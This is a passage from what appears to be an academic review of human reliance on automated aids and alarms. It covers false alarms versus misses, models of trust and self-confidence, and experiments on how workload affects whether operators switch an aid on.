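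| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures ($d'$) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

$d'$ measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, and is zero for someone who is guessing. In their text, Dixon and colleagues report a larger tracking error with a perfect alarm than with no alarm, but describe the perfect alarm as better, so the two figures appear to be swapped.

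As the model predicts, people whose alarm missed failures tracked worse but responded to true alarms as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms slowed responses and also made tracking worse, even in trials where the alarm stayed silent. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so people could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance on silence are not entirely independent, and that false alarms do more harm overall. They cite a 2005 drone study by Wickens, Dixon and Johnson in which false alarms disrupted the pilots' other tasks at least as much as misses did.

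Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The sound of frequent alarms may itself disrupt attention. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may convince people that the aid is bad in general. Or people may read the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt the last explanation because responses were slower in the false-alarm group, but the design of the experiment makes it plausible. The alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and was true only 56% of the time. Someone who expects an unreliable alarm within seconds has good reason to read a difficult gauge beforehand, even if she trusts the alarm to sound when something is wrong.

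A defender of the model can also reply that Dixon and Wickens claimed only relative independence, and that alarms in 90% of trials are an extreme case. Wickens and Colcombe's experiments support this reply. Student pilots kept a cursor inside a box while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An alert for these conflicts was right for 75% of aircraft in both experiments, but its threshold differed. It made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second.

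The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses had less tracking error (245 against 274), as the model predicts. They were also much better at detecting conflicts, with a $d'$ of 3.38 against 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, which comes from comparing two separate groups of 12 pilots. Contrary to the model, response times suggest that with a simple on-off alert, the pilots who got more false alarms complied more with the alert as well as relying more on its silence.

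The experiments are easier to reconcile if one looks at what each alarm did.

| Alarm | Stated reliability | Hazards it caught | Alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues, mostly false alarms | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Wickens and colleagues, mostly misses | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 60% | 100% | 56% |
| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 60% | 20% | 100% |
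| Wickens and Colcombe, equal errors | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, mostly false alarms | 75% | 91% | 72% |

False alarms clearly harmed the other task when little more than half of the alarms were true, and did no apparent harm when 72% were. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low alarm threshold for this reason, but warn that it may not work where hazards are so rare that most alarms are false.

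The studies calculated reliability differently. Wickens and colleagues counted four errors against ten failures, which leaves out the time when the alarm was correctly silent, whereas Dixon and colleagues counted every trial. A designer who knows only that an alarm is 70% reliable therefore cannot tell whether it will help.

### When a poor aid still pays overall

A busy operator can gain overall by handing a task to an aid less accurate than she is, even though she does worse on that task, if the attention it frees is valuable enough elsewhere. Suppose she has to judge 100 gauge readings an hour and spends the rest of the hour searching for targets. By hand, each reading takes her 6 seconds and she is right 85% of the time. An aid is right 65% of the time, and accepting its answer takes 1 second. She loses 10 points for each error.

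| | Loss from gauge errors | Time left for searching | Total if a second of searching earns 0.2 | Total if it earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 150 | 3,000 s | 450 | 1,650 |
| With the aid | 350 | 3,500 s | 350 | 1,750 |

In both cases, the aid more than doubles the operator's errors on the gauges. When searching earns little, she is 100 points worse off with the aid. When searching earns more, she gains 300 points from the extra 500 seconds and loses 200 on the gauges, so she is 100 points better off. An experimenter who scored only the gauges would conclude that the aid was below the break-even point and that she was misusing it.

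In general, let $a$ be her accuracy on the aided task when she has the aid, $\Delta t$ the seconds it saves per case, $L$ the loss from an error and $\lambda$ the price of attention. Having the aid is worthwhile when

$$a > h - \frac{\lambda\,\Delta t}{L}.$$

If she never checks, $a$ is the aid's reliability. If she checks, $a$ may be higher, but $\Delta t$ is smaller. $\Delta t$ can be negative, as it was for the pilots with a miss-prone alarm, who watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did. The next table shows how accurate she must be on the gauges for the aid to be worthwhile.

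| Price of attention | Aid saves 5 seconds per case | Aid saves 1 second | Aid costs 2 extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 83% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 81% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 79% | 97% |

When an operator has more work to do at the same time, a poor aid becomes more acceptable if it frees her attention, but less acceptable if she has to keep watching it. So no single break-even reliability can apply to all busy operators.

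The gain is not always due to the aid. At a price of 0.7, the accuracy she needs falls to 50%. If normal and abnormal readings are equally common, she could reach that by guessing, so the benefit would come from neglecting the gauges. A fair test of a poor aid would also compare it with a quick glance at each reading, not just with careful manual work.

Some evidence suggests that people make this trade. In Schuler's laboratory studies, participants accepted less accuracy in detecting threats so they could attend more to a tracking task. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), 24 pilots flew one or two simulated drones. They performed worse with two, but the drop was smaller when they received some information by sound or when automation kept the drones on course.

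Freeing attention does not always improve the other work, however. In the eye-tracking study, pilots with a perfect alarm spent more of their time looking at the search window than unaided pilots, but they found no more of the camouflaged targets. The poor alarms did not produce an overall gain either. The one with many false alarms hardly reduced the time pilots spent on the gauges, and the one with many misses increased it.

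## Psychological models of the choice between aid and manual work

Operators could work out whether to use an aid if they knew all the quantities in the earlier calculations, but in practice they have to learn from experience how good the aid is and how well they would do without it. Psychological models describe how operators form these judgements and when they act on them.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

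The best-known models began with experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, using a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. The operator ran two pumps and a heater, each by hand or under automatic control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people in the 1992 experiment completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each. A pump responded inaccurately in trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

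Lee and Moray modeled these changes as a time series in which trust after each trial depends partly on trust after the previous one. Trust therefore has *inertia*, meaning that a fault lowers it over several trials and it recovers gradually after the repair.

The choice of mode depended on both operators' trust in the automation and their *self-confidence*, their confidence that they could control the plant by hand. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise (Gao and Lee, 2006, *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*). Lee's original dissertation (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a time-series model based on both ratings and each operator's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three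 automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

These percentages don't measure how much trust and self-confidence contribute, because the model also includes the biases and, according to Gao and Lee, previous use. An operator who never changes mode is easy to predict from previous use alone. Dzindolet and colleagues note that operators in these experiments rarely changed mode during a session, even after a failure.

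### From preference to switching

Gao and Lee proposed a mechanism for this reluctance to switch, based on *decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993). In that theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of a choice, and each new impression adds to a running preference. The person decides when the preference for one option passes a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to repeated choices, where each decision affects what the operator can learn before the next one.

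In their model, the aid and the operator each have a true capability $C$, and the operator holds a belief $B$ about each. She updates each belief at every step:

$$B(n) = \begin{cases} B(n-1) + \dfrac{1}{b_1}\,[\,C(n-1) - B(n-1)\,] & \text{if she can observe performance} \\[2ex] B(n-1) + \dfrac{1}{b_0}\,[\,B_0 - B(n-1)\,] & \text{if she cannot.} \end{cases}$$

When she can observe performance, her belief moves towards the truth, faster if $b_1$ is small. When she cannot, it drifts back towards her initial belief $B_0$. Trust $T$ follows her belief about the aid, and self-confidence $S$ follows her belief about herself:

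$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B_{\text{aid}}(n) + \varepsilon$$

$$S(n) = (1-s)\,S(n-1) + s\,B_{\text{self}}(n) + \varepsilon$$

A small $s$ gives both $T$ and $S$ more inertia, and $\varepsilon$ stands for random fluctuations, which differ between $T$ and $S$. The operator's preference for the aid is $P(n) = T(n) - S(n)$. She switches the aid on when $P$ rises above a threshold $\theta$ and off when it falls below $-\theta$. In between, she keeps the current mode.

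The table traces a short run without random fluctuations. It uses three of Gao and Lee's values, $b_1 = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.27$. The capability values are invented. The aid's capability is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.1 during a fault, and the operator's is always 0.5.

| Trial | Aid's capability | Belief about aid | Trust | Preference for aid | Mode for next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
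| Start | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Aid |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Aid |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Aid |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Aid |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Aid |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.03 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.17 | Manual |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.26 | Manual |
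| 10 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.32 | Aid |

After the second trial, the operator believes the aid performs worse than she does, but she uses it for three more trials. Once it works again, she takes five trials to go back to it.

This recovery depends on her being able to see how the aid would perform while it is off. Air traffic controllers can do this with radar information they choose not to use, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. If she learned nothing while working by hand, her belief would only drift back towards 0.9. With Gao and Lee's value of $b_0 = 50$, she would switch the aid on again after about 90 trials. Gao and Lee suggest that whether operators can observe an aid without using it may explain why they returned to repaired automation quickly in some experiments and slowly in others.

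Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a similar plant, where faults affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. This is a weak test, because they chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. They also report fits for other parameter values. In one condition, the variance explained fell from 79% to 6% without a threshold and to 4% with a very high one, but only to 77% without inertia in trust and self-confidence ($s = 1$). The data therefore support a reluctance to switch much more strongly than they support any particular account of how gradually trust changes.

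### Where workload could enter

Gao and Lee's model contains no term for workload, but workload could plausibly affect several parts of it. The next table shows how long the operator would keep using a faulty aid when one part of the example changes and the rest stay the same. The links to workload are extrapolations from the model, not findings.

| What a heavy workload might do | Change in the example | Faulty trials before she takes over | Treatment by Gao and Lee |
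|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5 | – |
| Lower her manual capability, and so her self-confidence | From 0.5 to 0.3 | She never does | An input, which they varied through faults |
| Leave her less time to observe the aid | $b_1$ from 2 to 10 | 19 | $b_1$ describes the interface, not her attention |
| Leave her less time to decide | $\theta$ from 0.27 to 0.10 | 3 | The original theory ties $\theta$ to the time limit, but they kept it constant |
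| Make saving effort more valuable | Add 0.2 to her preference | She never does | Absent |

Workload could therefore make the operator keep a bad aid or drop it sooner. With a manual capability of 0.3, she would still do better by hand than with the faulty aid, but the difference would be too small to pass the threshold.

In this example, lower self-confidence and placing more value on saving effort have the same effect on her choices, so a record of when the aid was on could not distinguish between them. Ratings of self-confidence could help. If people use an aid more under load while their self-confidence stays the same, saving effort is the more likely reason. Self-confidence does not always fall when work gets harder. In one of Patton's experiments, it stayed the same across two levels of difficulty.

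Setup effort would make the operator less likely to use the aid. If it raised only the threshold for switching the aid on, from 0.27 to 0.42, she would never go back to the repaired aid, because her preference cannot exceed 0.40. This is the psychological counterpart of Kirlik's setup cost.

The threshold also affects how an aid's reliability should influence choices in experiments. With a manual capability of 0.5 and no random fluctuations, an operator eventually turns off an aid whose capability is below 0.23 and turns on one whose capability is above 0.77. Between those values she stays in the mode she started in, so she may treat a fairly good aid and a fairly poor one alike. If workload lowers her own capability to 0.3, the limits become 0.03 and 0.57. She then accepts worse aids, but her choice still depends on the aid's quality.

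### How people learn an aid's reliability

The belief rule gives recent experience the most weight. With $b_1 = 2$, the latest observation counts for half of the new belief and the one before it for a quarter. This may suit a plant where the operator can see how well the pump is working, but many aids are either right or wrong in each case. If an operator believes that such an aid is right 90% of the time and then sees it make an error, her estimate falls to 45% with $b_1 = 2$ and to 81% with $b_1 = 10$.

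Slower learning prevents this overreaction but delays the response to a real change. With $b_1 = 10$, she needs about seven observations to correct half the error in her belief. If she is so busy that she checks only one case in five, seven observations take about 35 cases. A heavy workload could therefore make reliance less sensitive to the aid's reliability simply because a busy person learns about that reliability more slowly.

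This rule also uses the same $b_1$ whether trust rises or falls, whereas in Lee and Moray's data, faults lowered trust much more than successes raised it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also reports an experiment in which 75 people made 40 judgements in a memory task. Each time, they answered alone, then saw an aid's advice and gave a final answer. An error by the aid lowered their trust more when their final answer was wrong, so trust depended on the outcome as well as on the aid's performance.

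People also have expectations about an aid before they use it. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that the aid for their soldier-detection task was imperfect and, before the students had seen it perform, asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. The average guess was about 14, compared with 46 for advice from an earlier participant.

Other models differ in what the operator learns. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) define trust as the perceived probability that an aid will be right in a given situation, so a person can trust it in clear weather and distrust it in fog. Williams links trust and self-confidence in a single computational model in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, whereas Gao and Lee's model updates them separately.

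### Riley's theory and Dzindolet's framework

Victor Riley's theory of operator reliance covers more influences than trust and self-confidence. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a summary of the 1997 review that Riley wrote with Parasuraman, also lists workload, risk, attitudes and *cognitive overhead*, the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid. In Riley's theory, these factors can combine or change one another's effects.

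For example, extra work might reduce an operator's confidence in her manual control, which favours the aid, or leave her no time to think about using it, which favours staying in the current mode. Without estimates of how strong each influence is, the theory is consistent with either result. Parasuraman and Riley acknowledge that the interactions between influences, and large individual differences, make automation use difficult to predict. The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure in an experiment than for predicting the result.

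Dzindolet and colleagues group the influences into cognitive, social and motivational processes. The cognitive process is *automation bias*, in which people adopt an aid's answer to save the effort of examining the evidence. The framework predicts this bias when people see the aid's answer before making up their own minds. In a version of the soldier-detection task with this order, participants were wrong on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

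That comparison leaves out how often the aid was right. If the same percentages applied to an aid that was right on 900 of 1,000 slides, people would make 27 errors on the 100 slides it got wrong and 117 on the 900 it got right. Most of the errors would then be on slides where people should have agreed with the aid.

In the social process, people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. This resembles Lee and Moray's difference between trust and self-confidence, but here both estimates can be biased, because people tend to overrate their own ability and expect too much of a new aid. People may also avoid an aid because they want to stay in control or feel they ought to do their own work.

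Workload affects reliance through the motivational process, which determines how much effort a person puts into the task. When people have more tasks to do, performing each one by hand becomes more burdensome, so they put in less effort and rely on the aid more. Fatigue and boredom have the same effect. But Dzindolet and colleagues expect these burdens to matter only when they outweigh the importance of the outcome. If so, a moderate rise in workload should not change reliance on an aid for a vital task.

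In the framework, making the aided task itself harder can lower people's opinion of their own performance, which favours the aid, but it can also make them feel that their contribution is indispensable, which favours manual work. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people had to think of uses for an object. People in groups of nine made less effort than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, the harder task.

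High cognitive overhead keeps people in the mode they started in, much as the threshold does in Gao and Lee's model. It therefore leads to misuse if the aid was on at the start and to disuse if it was off.

The framework predicts that people put more effort into manual work when more is at stake, which should increase disuse of a superior aid. But Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their experiments. These predictions conflict unless larger rewards also make people judge the aid more accurately.

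### Misjudging the options and choosing against one's judgement

In 2007 Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce separated two sources of misuse and disuse of automation. A person makes an *appraisal error* when she misjudges whether the aid or manual work is better, and an *intent error* when she knows which is better but chooses the other. Better information should reduce appraisal errors but may not affect intent errors.

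The students who chose to be paid for their own answers after learning that their aid had done far better seem to have made an intent error, although some may not have believed the feedback. Their reasons suggest a mixture of intent and appraisal errors. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which points to an appraisal error if the aid was better. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work (17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those advised by a person).

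Some of these choices were not errors. Among students who learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of mistakes, 71% pointed out that choosing the aid would not earn them more. But giving students information about the aid's superior performance, whether after every trial, at the end or both, reduced disuse, so appraisal errors probably explained part of it.

A busy operator may use a less accurate aid to save attention, or leave a more accurate one off because there is no time to set it up. Either choice can be sensible but look like an intent error. To identify an intent error, a researcher therefore has to find out which option the operator considers better overall, including the effort, rather than which is more accurate.

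### Does trust drive reliance?

Trust is central to most of these models, so the weak correlation that Patton found between trust and reliance needs an explanation. The average correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton calls this a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the 25 listed correlations. Weighting them by sample size gives just over 0.16, which doesn't change the conclusion.

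The average combines several kinds of behaviour. The next table separates them, using simple averages of Patton's figures.

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on or using an aid | 6 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |
| Compliance | 10 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Reliance on silence, by Patton's definition | 9 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |

The evidence on switching automation on is especially limited. Three of the six correlations come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people, and all three are negative. Two come from experiments by Muir and Moray with six people each. One of these two is 0.71, the highest value in the review, but with six people it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97.

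The correlation between trust and reliance varies more than chance alone would explain, probably because it depends on the kind of aid. In a study of 360 people, Chien and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 for an aid with a lower degree of automation and 0.09 for one with a higher degree.

A low correlation between trust and reliance across people is also compatible with Lee and Moray's rule that operators use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 8 and her self-confidence at 9, while another rates them at 5 and 3. Under this rule, the first works by hand and the second uses the aid, so the operator with more trust relies on the aid less.

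To see how far this can reduce the correlation, suppose that reliance is proportional to the difference between trust and self-confidence, that both vary equally across people, and that they have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. The correlation between trust and reliance is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The predicted correlation is 0.71 if trust and self-confidence are unrelated and 0.50 if the correlation between them, $\rho$, is 0.5. It falls to 0.15 only if $\rho$ is about 0.96, which is hard to believe. But if self-confidence varies twice as much as trust, a $\rho$ of 0.35 lowers it to about 0.16. Leaving out self-confidence could therefore explain the weak correlation, but only under particular conditions. Imprecise ratings and individual biases would weaken it further.

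The correlations are also weak evidence of what happens when an aid changes. People who all use the same aid may differ only slightly in trust, and for reasons unrelated to its quality. Some of the studies Patton reviewed varied the aid's reliability, and in those, trust and reliance rose and fell together. But the changes in trust may not have caused the changes in reliance. Reliability could have affected each separately, and relying on an aid may itself increase trust, as Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989.

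A test of whether trust affects reliance would have to change trust while keeping the aid the same. A 2021 study by Bowden and colleagues, which Patton cites, came close by changing what people believed about an aid's reliability. Trust and reliance again changed together. This supports the idea that beliefs affect reliance, but people could act on those beliefs without trust having a separate effect.

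*The dynamics of trust* compared human and automated partners in simulated process control and found the same relationship between trust and task allocation with both, though it was weaker with human partners.

Trust may predict how much people check an aid better than it predicts whether they turn it on. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the aid, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. The average excludes a study in which people had to click for more information, where the correlation was positive (0.35). It is only suggestive, because it rests on three correlations from two groups, one of 35 people and one of six. Lee's dissertation also found that operators in the plant monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

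In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did four simulated flight tasks at once, with optional automation for each. Neither their general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this system after each trial predicted how long they kept it on. However, with only 17 people, even a true correlation of 0.5 between general trust and use would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

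The aviators did accept the system's suggestions to switch on the automation more often when they rated their workload higher. The system made these suggestions only after performance on a task had dropped below a set level, so the aviators may have been responding to their poor results as well as to the workload.

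## Whether busy people switch an aid on more often

In both the helicopter model and the psychological models, a heavier workload can make an operator more or less likely to switch on an aid. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to vary the workload while people are free to turn an aid on and off. Few have done so, and their results range from no effect to a large one.

### Early experiments and pilots' own accounts

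Victor Riley's theory of reliance lists workload among the influences on automation use, and he ran some of the first tests in the mid-1990s. Neither the students nor the pilots he studied used an aid more when he made the task harder. According to Patton, Riley also found that people who were less accurate by hand did not use the aid more, but he changed so many variables at once that the effect of difficulty is hard to isolate. In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (1995), Riley warned flight deck designers that problems with how pilots use automation can be subtle yet severe.

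Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) told people in advance that their work was about to get harder, and found only a trend towards using the aid more. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995), in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, had people do tracking, resource management and several monitoring tasks at once. When automation did the tracking, people managed resources better, monitored more accurately and reported a lower workload, so they had good reason to want it when they were busy. Yet Patton reports that difficulty had no effect on their use of automation.

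That experiment had only 10 participants. If each of them worked at both levels of difficulty, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change in use was at least as large as the standard deviation of people's changes. It had about a 14% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Patton later found with ships on a screen.

Pilots often give workload as a reason for using automation, as several of Berg and Sheridan's pilots did. Writing about young pilots, Bender et al. (2025) still list mental workload among the influences on the decision to use automation.

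These accounts do not necessarily conflict with the experiments. A pilot who explains why she used the autopilot on a busy approach may have used it just as much on quiet ones. She may also be thinking of far heavier workloads than a laboratory task produces. If some pilots use an aid more under load while others use it less, the average may not change even though workload affects many individual decisions.

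### Harder work alongside the aided task

Patton's first experiment was much larger, with 155 undergraduates at the start and 143 in most of the analyses. Participants did two tasks at once on a split screen. On one side, a truck filled with packages in 19 to 29 seconds, and they had three seconds to dispatch it once full. On the other, they had four seconds to match a string of letters to one of four options.

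The aid helped only with the trucks. To signal that a truck was full, the aid displayed "DISPATCH" in large red letters, but the participant still had to click the button. In every 15 trucks, it made one miss and one false alarm, so it was right about 87% of the time.

Patton raised the load only in the matching task, by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. Participants tried each version with and without the aid, then chose whether to have it for the whole next block.

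| | Easy letters | Hard letters |
|---|---|---|
| Packages matched correctly | 93% | 81% |
| Trucks dispatched on time | 63% | 57% |
| Workload rating (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| Self-confidence in dispatching trucks by hand (1 to 10) | 6.55 | 6.33 |
| Chose the aid | 55% | 60% |

The harder letters clearly made people worse at both tasks, but the difference in their use of the aid was not statistically significant. If load had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time ($p = .26$).

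The test statistic Patton reports implies that 50 people made different choices under the two loads. Of these, 29 chose the aid only with the hard letters and 21 only with the easy ones. The other two thirds of participants made the same choice both times. Given these numbers, the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 15, so the experiment rules out a large average effect of this increase in load, but not a modest one.

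The order in which people first tried the two modes affected their later choices more than the load did. Those who began by hand later chose the aid 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who began with the aid ($p = .04$). Patton had expected the opposite, and suggests that people notice an aid's benefit more if they have first done the task without it.

### Harder work in the aided task

In Patton's second experiment, the load came from the aided task itself, which was the only task. Fifty people recruited online each steered a ship around a screen and watched how the other ships moved in response. One of the other ships was hostile and either hunted or shadowed the participant's ship. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and which of the two it was doing. The aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow or red.

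The screen showed 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships, in random order. After 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid, each person did eight trials, two at each load, in which the aid stayed off unless they turned it on. The table compares their choices with how well people did in the earlier trials.

| Other ships | Correct by hand | Correct with the aid | Gain from the aid | Turned the aid on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
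| 5 | 36% | 54% | 18 points | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 11 points | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 17 points | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 19 points | 63% |

Use did not differ significantly among the four loads in an overall test ($p = .13$). Patton then compared only the lightest and heaviest loads, and that difference was significant ($p = .03$). Four loads make six possible pairs, so one significant pair is weak evidence.

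However, the overall test was poorly suited to Patton's prediction that use would rise with load, because it tests for any pattern of differences. The four averages lie almost exactly on a straight line, and a test for a steady rise, calculated from the reported figures, gives a $p$ of about .02. Load probably increased use, but only by about 11 points when the number of ships quadrupled.

An inconsistency in the reported numbers casts some doubt on this conclusion. Patton reports that people turned the aid on and left it on in 67% of trials overall, but the four averages in the table imply 57%, since each load had the same number of trials. Leaving out trials in which people turned the aid off again can't explain the difference, because that would lower the 57%. The difference is almost as large as the effect of load, and at least one of the reported numbers may be wrong.

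The aid also became less reliable as the load increased. By the end of a trial, it had highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% of the time with 20. People's own accuracy fell too, so the aid improved their results by about as much with 20 ships as with 5. Even if people who turned it on more often with 20 ships were ignoring its lower reliability, this did not make them less accurate.

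People's accuracy by hand was almost uncorrelated with how often they turned on the aid ($r = .007$). Some people never used it, even though they were right less than 20% of the time without it.

The third experiment used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships, and 86 people remained in the analysis. To separate the task's actual difficulty from its perceived difficulty, Patton showed one group 2 ships before 15 and the other group 28 ships before 15. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28. Instead, people rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97 out of 5 after 2 ships and 4.15 after 28, though the difference was not significant. A pilot study with 30 people had hinted at the same reversal.

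The number of ships, however, made a large difference. People turned on the aid in 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. The rise from 2 to 15 ships was significant ($p < .001$), but the rise from 15 to 28 was not ($p = .38$).

The low figure for two ships may partly reflect how little the aid could contribute. It showed which ship looked hostile, but not whether that ship was hunting or shadowing. With only two ships, a person who guessed would pick the right one half the time. The number of ships therefore changed both the person's workload and the usefulness of the aid.

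### Did people respond to how busy they felt?

Patton's abstract reports that perceived workload influenced automation use in the third experiment. The condition averages fit this interpretation, because ratings of workload and difficulty, like use, rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and only slightly between 15 and 28. But workload ratings did not predict use in a regression that also included the number of ships, trust, self-confidence, and difficulty ratings. Only the number of ships ($p = .004$) and self-confidence ($p = .002$) did.

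In that regression, each extra ship raised the odds of turning on the aid by about 6%, so going from 2 ships to 15 roughly doubled them. Each one-point drop in self-confidence on a five-point scale raised the odds by 57%. The 6% figure is only an average, because the regression applies the same effect on the odds to every extra ship. Use rose by 33 percentage points over the first 13 extra ships, but by 5 over the next 13.

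Perceived workload and difficulty also did not predict use when Patton left the number of ships out of the regression. Feeling overloaded could still matter. If overload lowers people's confidence and lower confidence leads them to use the aid, a regression that holds confidence constant removes that part of the effect. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may describe the same experience as another's 3. And people rated each block after finishing it, so if the aid made a block easier, those who used it would give lower ratings.

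A more direct test would compare each person's choices when they felt more and less busy. The experiment with US Army aviators provides some evidence of this kind.

### Army aviators and prompts to switch on

Ranes and colleagues had 17 aviators monitor systems, answer communications, track a target and manage resources in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could switch on automation for any of these tasks at any time, with or without a prompt. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

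Neither reliability nor the order of easy and hard stretches significantly affected how much the aviators used the automation. But comparing the two orders is a weak test of the effect of load, because both kinds of trial mixed light and heavy work. The difficulty settings were 3, 9, 6, 9, 3 in one and 9, 3, 9, 6, 9 in the other, which average 6 and 7.2 if the stretches were equally long. In that case, an aviator who used automation 50% of the time at the lowest setting, 60% at the middle one and 70% at the highest would use it 60% of the time overall in the first kind of trial and 64% in the second. An experiment with 17 people could easily miss a difference of four points.

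The kind of task mattered much more. The table shows how often the aviators switched on automation without a prompt, out of 68 opportunities for each task.

| Task | Switched on without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 (35%) |

Ranes and colleagues point out that resource management and tracking need continuous attention. An aid that takes over such a task frees attention throughout the trial, whereas one that handles an occasional radio call does so only if the operator would otherwise have to keep listening for calls. The pattern therefore fits the idea that people switch on the aids that free the most attention, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

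The aviators' average workload rating was 20.78 where they accepted a prompt and 15.85 where they did not. Accepting a prompt, which Ranes and colleagues call "compliance", is a form of switching on an aid, because the aviator chooses to hand over the task. For the difference in ratings, the main analysis gave $p < .001$ and a second method, used as a check, gave $p = .036$.

Ranes and colleagues suggest that busy aviators accept outside guidance to save attention. This is plausible, since a prompt spares them from having to remember the aid and decide when to use it. But the experimenters did not control the workload that aviators reported, so performing poorly could have led aviators both to report a higher workload and to accept prompts. Having to supervise the automation after accepting a prompt could also have raised their workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues report no corresponding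 result for switching the aid on without a prompt, so the study does not show whether busy people would do so on their own.

The null result for reliability is weak too. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. The aviators may also have missed the difference in five minutes, especially since the experimenters produced it by adjusting response delays and performance limits.

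Other experiments with optional aids have had mixed results on whether reliability affects use. Patton cites a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues in which people used a route planner more when it was more reliable. In several experiments by Chavaillaz and Sauer, however, reliability affected whether people relied on the automation too much, but not which level of automation they chose. Reliability may therefore affect how people use an aid once it is on more than whether they switch it on.

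None of these results shows that a heavy workload makes people indifferent to an aid's reliability. Ranes and colleagues varied both workload and reliability, but they report the two effects separately and do not say whether the effect of reliability shrank as workload rose.

### Why load sometimes has no effect

Patton's experiments are the easiest to compare because they recorded similar measures. The table shows accuracy on the aided task, but for the second experiment it includes only trials done by hand. That experiment also did not measure workload or self-confidence at each load level.

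| Increase in load | Accuracy | Workload rating | Self-confidence | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, easy to hard letters | 63% to 57% | 3.33 to 3.55 | No significant change | 55% to 60% |
| Second, 5 to 20 ships | 36% to 16% | – | – | 52% to 63% |
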